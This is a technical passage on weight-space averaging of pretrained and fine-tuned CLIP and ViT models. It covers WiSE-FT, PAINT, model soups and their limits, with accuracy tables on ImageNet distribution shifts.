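The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is 0 for the pretrained model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. The average includes the head, so for CLIP it mixes the zero-shot head with the trained one. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no extra compute to run, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no further training.

The table compares the averaged models with the originals for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px fine-tuned on ImageNet.

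| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Trained linear head | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Trained linear head, averaged at $\alpha=0.5$ | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged at $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging raised accuracy under distribution shift by 8.3 pp over full fine-tuning and 3.5 pp over the zero-shot model. It also raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 pp, so there was no trade-off between the two here. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, from 65.4% to 79.9%.

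Averaging also helps with other kinds of shift. It improved on full fine-tuning by 3.5 pp on satellite images from new regions and by 6.2 pp on wildlife photographs from new cameras, even though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both. On two tests of video frames, the gains were 9.0 and 23.2 pp. ID accuracy fell by at most 0.3 pp on any of the six additional shifts that Wortsman and colleagues tried. On textures, ID accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.6%.

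WiSE-FT also compares well with LP-FT, which starts fine-tuning from a better head. In *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) list 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet for both methods with CLIP ViT-B/16. On the shifted sets, WiSE-FT averaged 63.0% and LP-FT 60.3%.

Averaging works with partial updates as well. For LoRA, the average of the old and new weights is

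$$(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha(W_0+BA)=W_0+\alpha BA$$

so the user only has to shrink the update. Kim and colleagues do this with adapters, which are small extra layers inside a frozen network. On CLIP ViT-B/32, their basic adapters scored 47.7% on the shifted sets, 1 pp below the zero-shot model. Halving the adapters' weights after training raised this to 53.5%. Freezing the original weights had therefore not been enough to protect accuracy on shifted data.

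### Why averaging can work

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that works poorly. Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs $v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x)$. One copy sets $w_1$ and $v_1$ to 1 and the other two weights to 0, while another sets $w_2$ and $v_2$ to 1 and the rest to 0. Both output $x$ for positive $x$, but their average has all four weights at 0.5 and outputs only $0.5x$. A similar problem arises when two networks are trained from different random weights, because nothing makes the same unit learn the same function in both.

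Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the two models usually still use their units in similar ways. If fine-tuning had changed the first copy's $w_1$ from 1 to 1.2, the average would be 1.1 and the output $1.1x$, halfway between the two. Wortsman and colleagues checked the straight line between CLIP's pretrained and fine-tuned weights. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, accuracy at every point was at least

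$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_1)$$

which is the score from choosing one of the two models at random for each image, with probability $\alpha$ for the fine-tuned one. Why the line stays this good is still an open problem.

A low-error path between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights explains why averaging them does no harm, but not why the average can beat both models. The average can do so only if the two models make different mistakes. This is easiest to analyse for a trained linear head on frozen features, because averaging the weights of two heads gives exactly the average of their scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot and trained heads disagreed, with one of them right, more often than two heads trained on separate halves of ImageNet did.

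Each head also tended to be more confident where it was more accurate. Measured by the gap between the two highest scores, the zero-shot head was more confident on shifted images and the trained head on ImageNet. Suppose the zero-shot head scores a sketch of a lemon at 8 for "lemon" and 3 for "tennis ball", while the trained head gives 5 and 6. The averages are 6.5 and 4.5, so the combined prediction matches the more confident head and is correct. When the two heads disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot head more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2.

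The average can be right even where both models are wrong. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found many such images in all five shifted sets. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, there were more of these images than the average's net gain in correct images over the better of the two models. Their example is a brown dog on grass, shown to two models trained on black dogs on floors, spotted cows on grass and brown camels on sand. Both models use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur.

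| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Cow |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Camel |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

Lin and colleagues call background and fur spurious features because they correlate with the label in the training data but not everywhere. In their theory, a shift in the data breaks each spurious feature's link to the label with some probability. A model that uses more of these features gives less weight to each, and the features' errors tend to favour different wrong classes. This goes against the usual advice to remove spurious features altogether.

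The theory assumes that both models' scores are on a similar scale. If the second model's scores in the example were three times as large, the averages would be 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, and the prediction would be wrong. Lin and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned CLIP is far too confident on shifted images. The earlier finding about confidence came from models with only a new linear head, so the two results don't conflict. Their method, BANG, limits confidence during fine-tuning with techniques such as label smoothing, then averages the models. It raised WiSE-FT's average accuracy on the five shifted sets by about 1.9 pp.

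These explanations are largely separate from feature distortion. In the one-feature linear network that illustrated distortion, the weight for the unseen direction never changes. The averaged network's prediction in that direction lies between those of the two models, so it can be more accurate than both only if one is too high and the other too low. The gain from averaging a linear head shows that the method can help even when the features have not changed.

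### Keeping accuracy on other tasks

WiSE-FT was designed for shifted versions of one task, but the same averaging can also help preserve the range of things a model recognises zero-shot. In Xia's runs on EuroSAT, averaging at $\alpha=0.5$ raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the satellite images was 94.5%.

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) developed this use in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* and called it PAINT. They fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder and kept the text-based head frozen, so the model could still classify images using any list of class names. They then chose the interpolation coefficient $\alpha$ to maximise the average of the model's validation accuracies on the new task and ImageNet.

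With CLIP ViT-L/14, PAINT raised accuracy on nine tasks by 15 to 60 pp, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1 pp in each case. The tasks included classifying cars, textures, traffic signs, house numbers and satellite images. Using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 or STL-10 in place of ImageNet gave similar results and values of $\alpha$. All five datasets are mostly everyday photographs, so they cannot show whether patching CLIP for satellite images makes it worse at reading digits.

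Ilharco and colleagues also patched one model for all nine tasks. Training on the nine datasets together and averaging once gave accuracy within 0.5 pp of a separate specialised model for each task. Learning the tasks one after another was harder, especially for the small ViT-B/32. Its combined accuracy on new and old tasks fell 4.6 pp below the pretrained model's without averaging, but rose by 11 pp with averaging after each task.

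PAINT sometimes improved recognition of classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Patching ViT-L/14 on half of EuroSAT's classes raised its accuracy on the other half by 7.3 percentage points. Consistent with this, Mai and colleagues found that fine-tuning can improve the features of absent classes closely related to those in the fine-tuning data. PAINT was more effective for larger CLIP models, whose weights and features changed less during fine-tuning.

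On other tasks, averaging seems to offer convenience more than a better trade-off between accuracy on old and new tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that it could match the trade-offs from early stopping, a penalty on weight changes or a lower learning rate, without retraining for each one. On shifted ImageNet data, however, Wortsman and colleagues found no ordinary training setting that matched the best averaged models.

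### Averaging several fine-tuned models

A model soup is an average of the weights of several fine-tuned models. People usually train with many settings, keep the best run and discard the rest. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging the runs often produces a better model, which needs no more compute or memory to run than a single one.

In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, a uniform soup of CLIP ViT-B/32 models reached 80.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for WiSE-FT, but the number of trained weights they list for the soup corresponds to 72 separately fine-tuned networks. On the shifted sets, the soup averaged 51.6% and WiSE-FT 52.4%, so the additional training runs improved in-distribution accuracy but were not a substitute for averaging with the pretrained model.

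### Where averaging falls short

ImageNet-RIB is a harder test because full fine-tuning with SGD does so much damage there. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the other variants for ViT-B/16 models with trained ImageNet heads. The third column is half the change from full fine-tuning, which is the expected result of choosing at random between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models.

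| Pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | Half of that change | WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | WiSE-FT, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 | +4.7 ($\alpha=0.6$) |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | −5.5 | −2.8 | +1.7 | +2.3 ($\alpha=0.3$) |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −38.0 | −19.0 | −18.1 | −1.6 ($\alpha=0.1$) |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −19.1 | −21.6 | −2.4 ($\alpha=0.1$) |

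For the two ImageNet models, averaging worked as Wortsman and colleagues would expect. The averaged LAION-2B model still lost 21.6 pp, more than a random choice between the pretrained and fine-tuned models would have lost. The straight line between their weights must therefore pass through a region of higher error on at least some datasets. With zero-shot heads, the averages of three CLIP ResNet-50 models did worse than both the pretrained and the fine-tuned versions. Averaging depends on fine-tuning staying close enough to the pretrained weights, so it is not a reliable way to repair a badly damaged model. Full fine-tuning with AdamW lost only 4.8 pp on the LAION-2B model, and averaging would probably work better after that, but Hwang and colleagues do not report that combination.

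The best values of $\alpha$ look much better, but Hwang and colleagues chose them using the test results, so they call the comparison unfair. For LAION-2B, the best average gave the fine-tuned model a weight of only 10% and still lost slightly more than linear probing's 2.0 percentage points.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the shifted data. In their main experiment, using the best $\alpha$ for each measure instead would have added only 0.3 pp on ImageNet and 0.5 pp on the shifted sets. The choice matters far more after more aggressive fine-tuning, and validation images from the fine-tuning task alone are not enough to choose either $\alpha$ or the learning rate. PAINT avoids this problem by choosing $\alpha$ with labelled images from another task, which are easier to find than images from an unknown future shift.

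The pretrained model also needs a usable head for the new classes. CLIP can make one from class names, but for a vision transformer pretrained on labelled images, Wortsman and colleagues had to match its old classes to ImageNet's by hand. At $\alpha=0.8$, averaging improved accuracy under distribution shift by 2.2 percentage points over full fine-tuning and changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.
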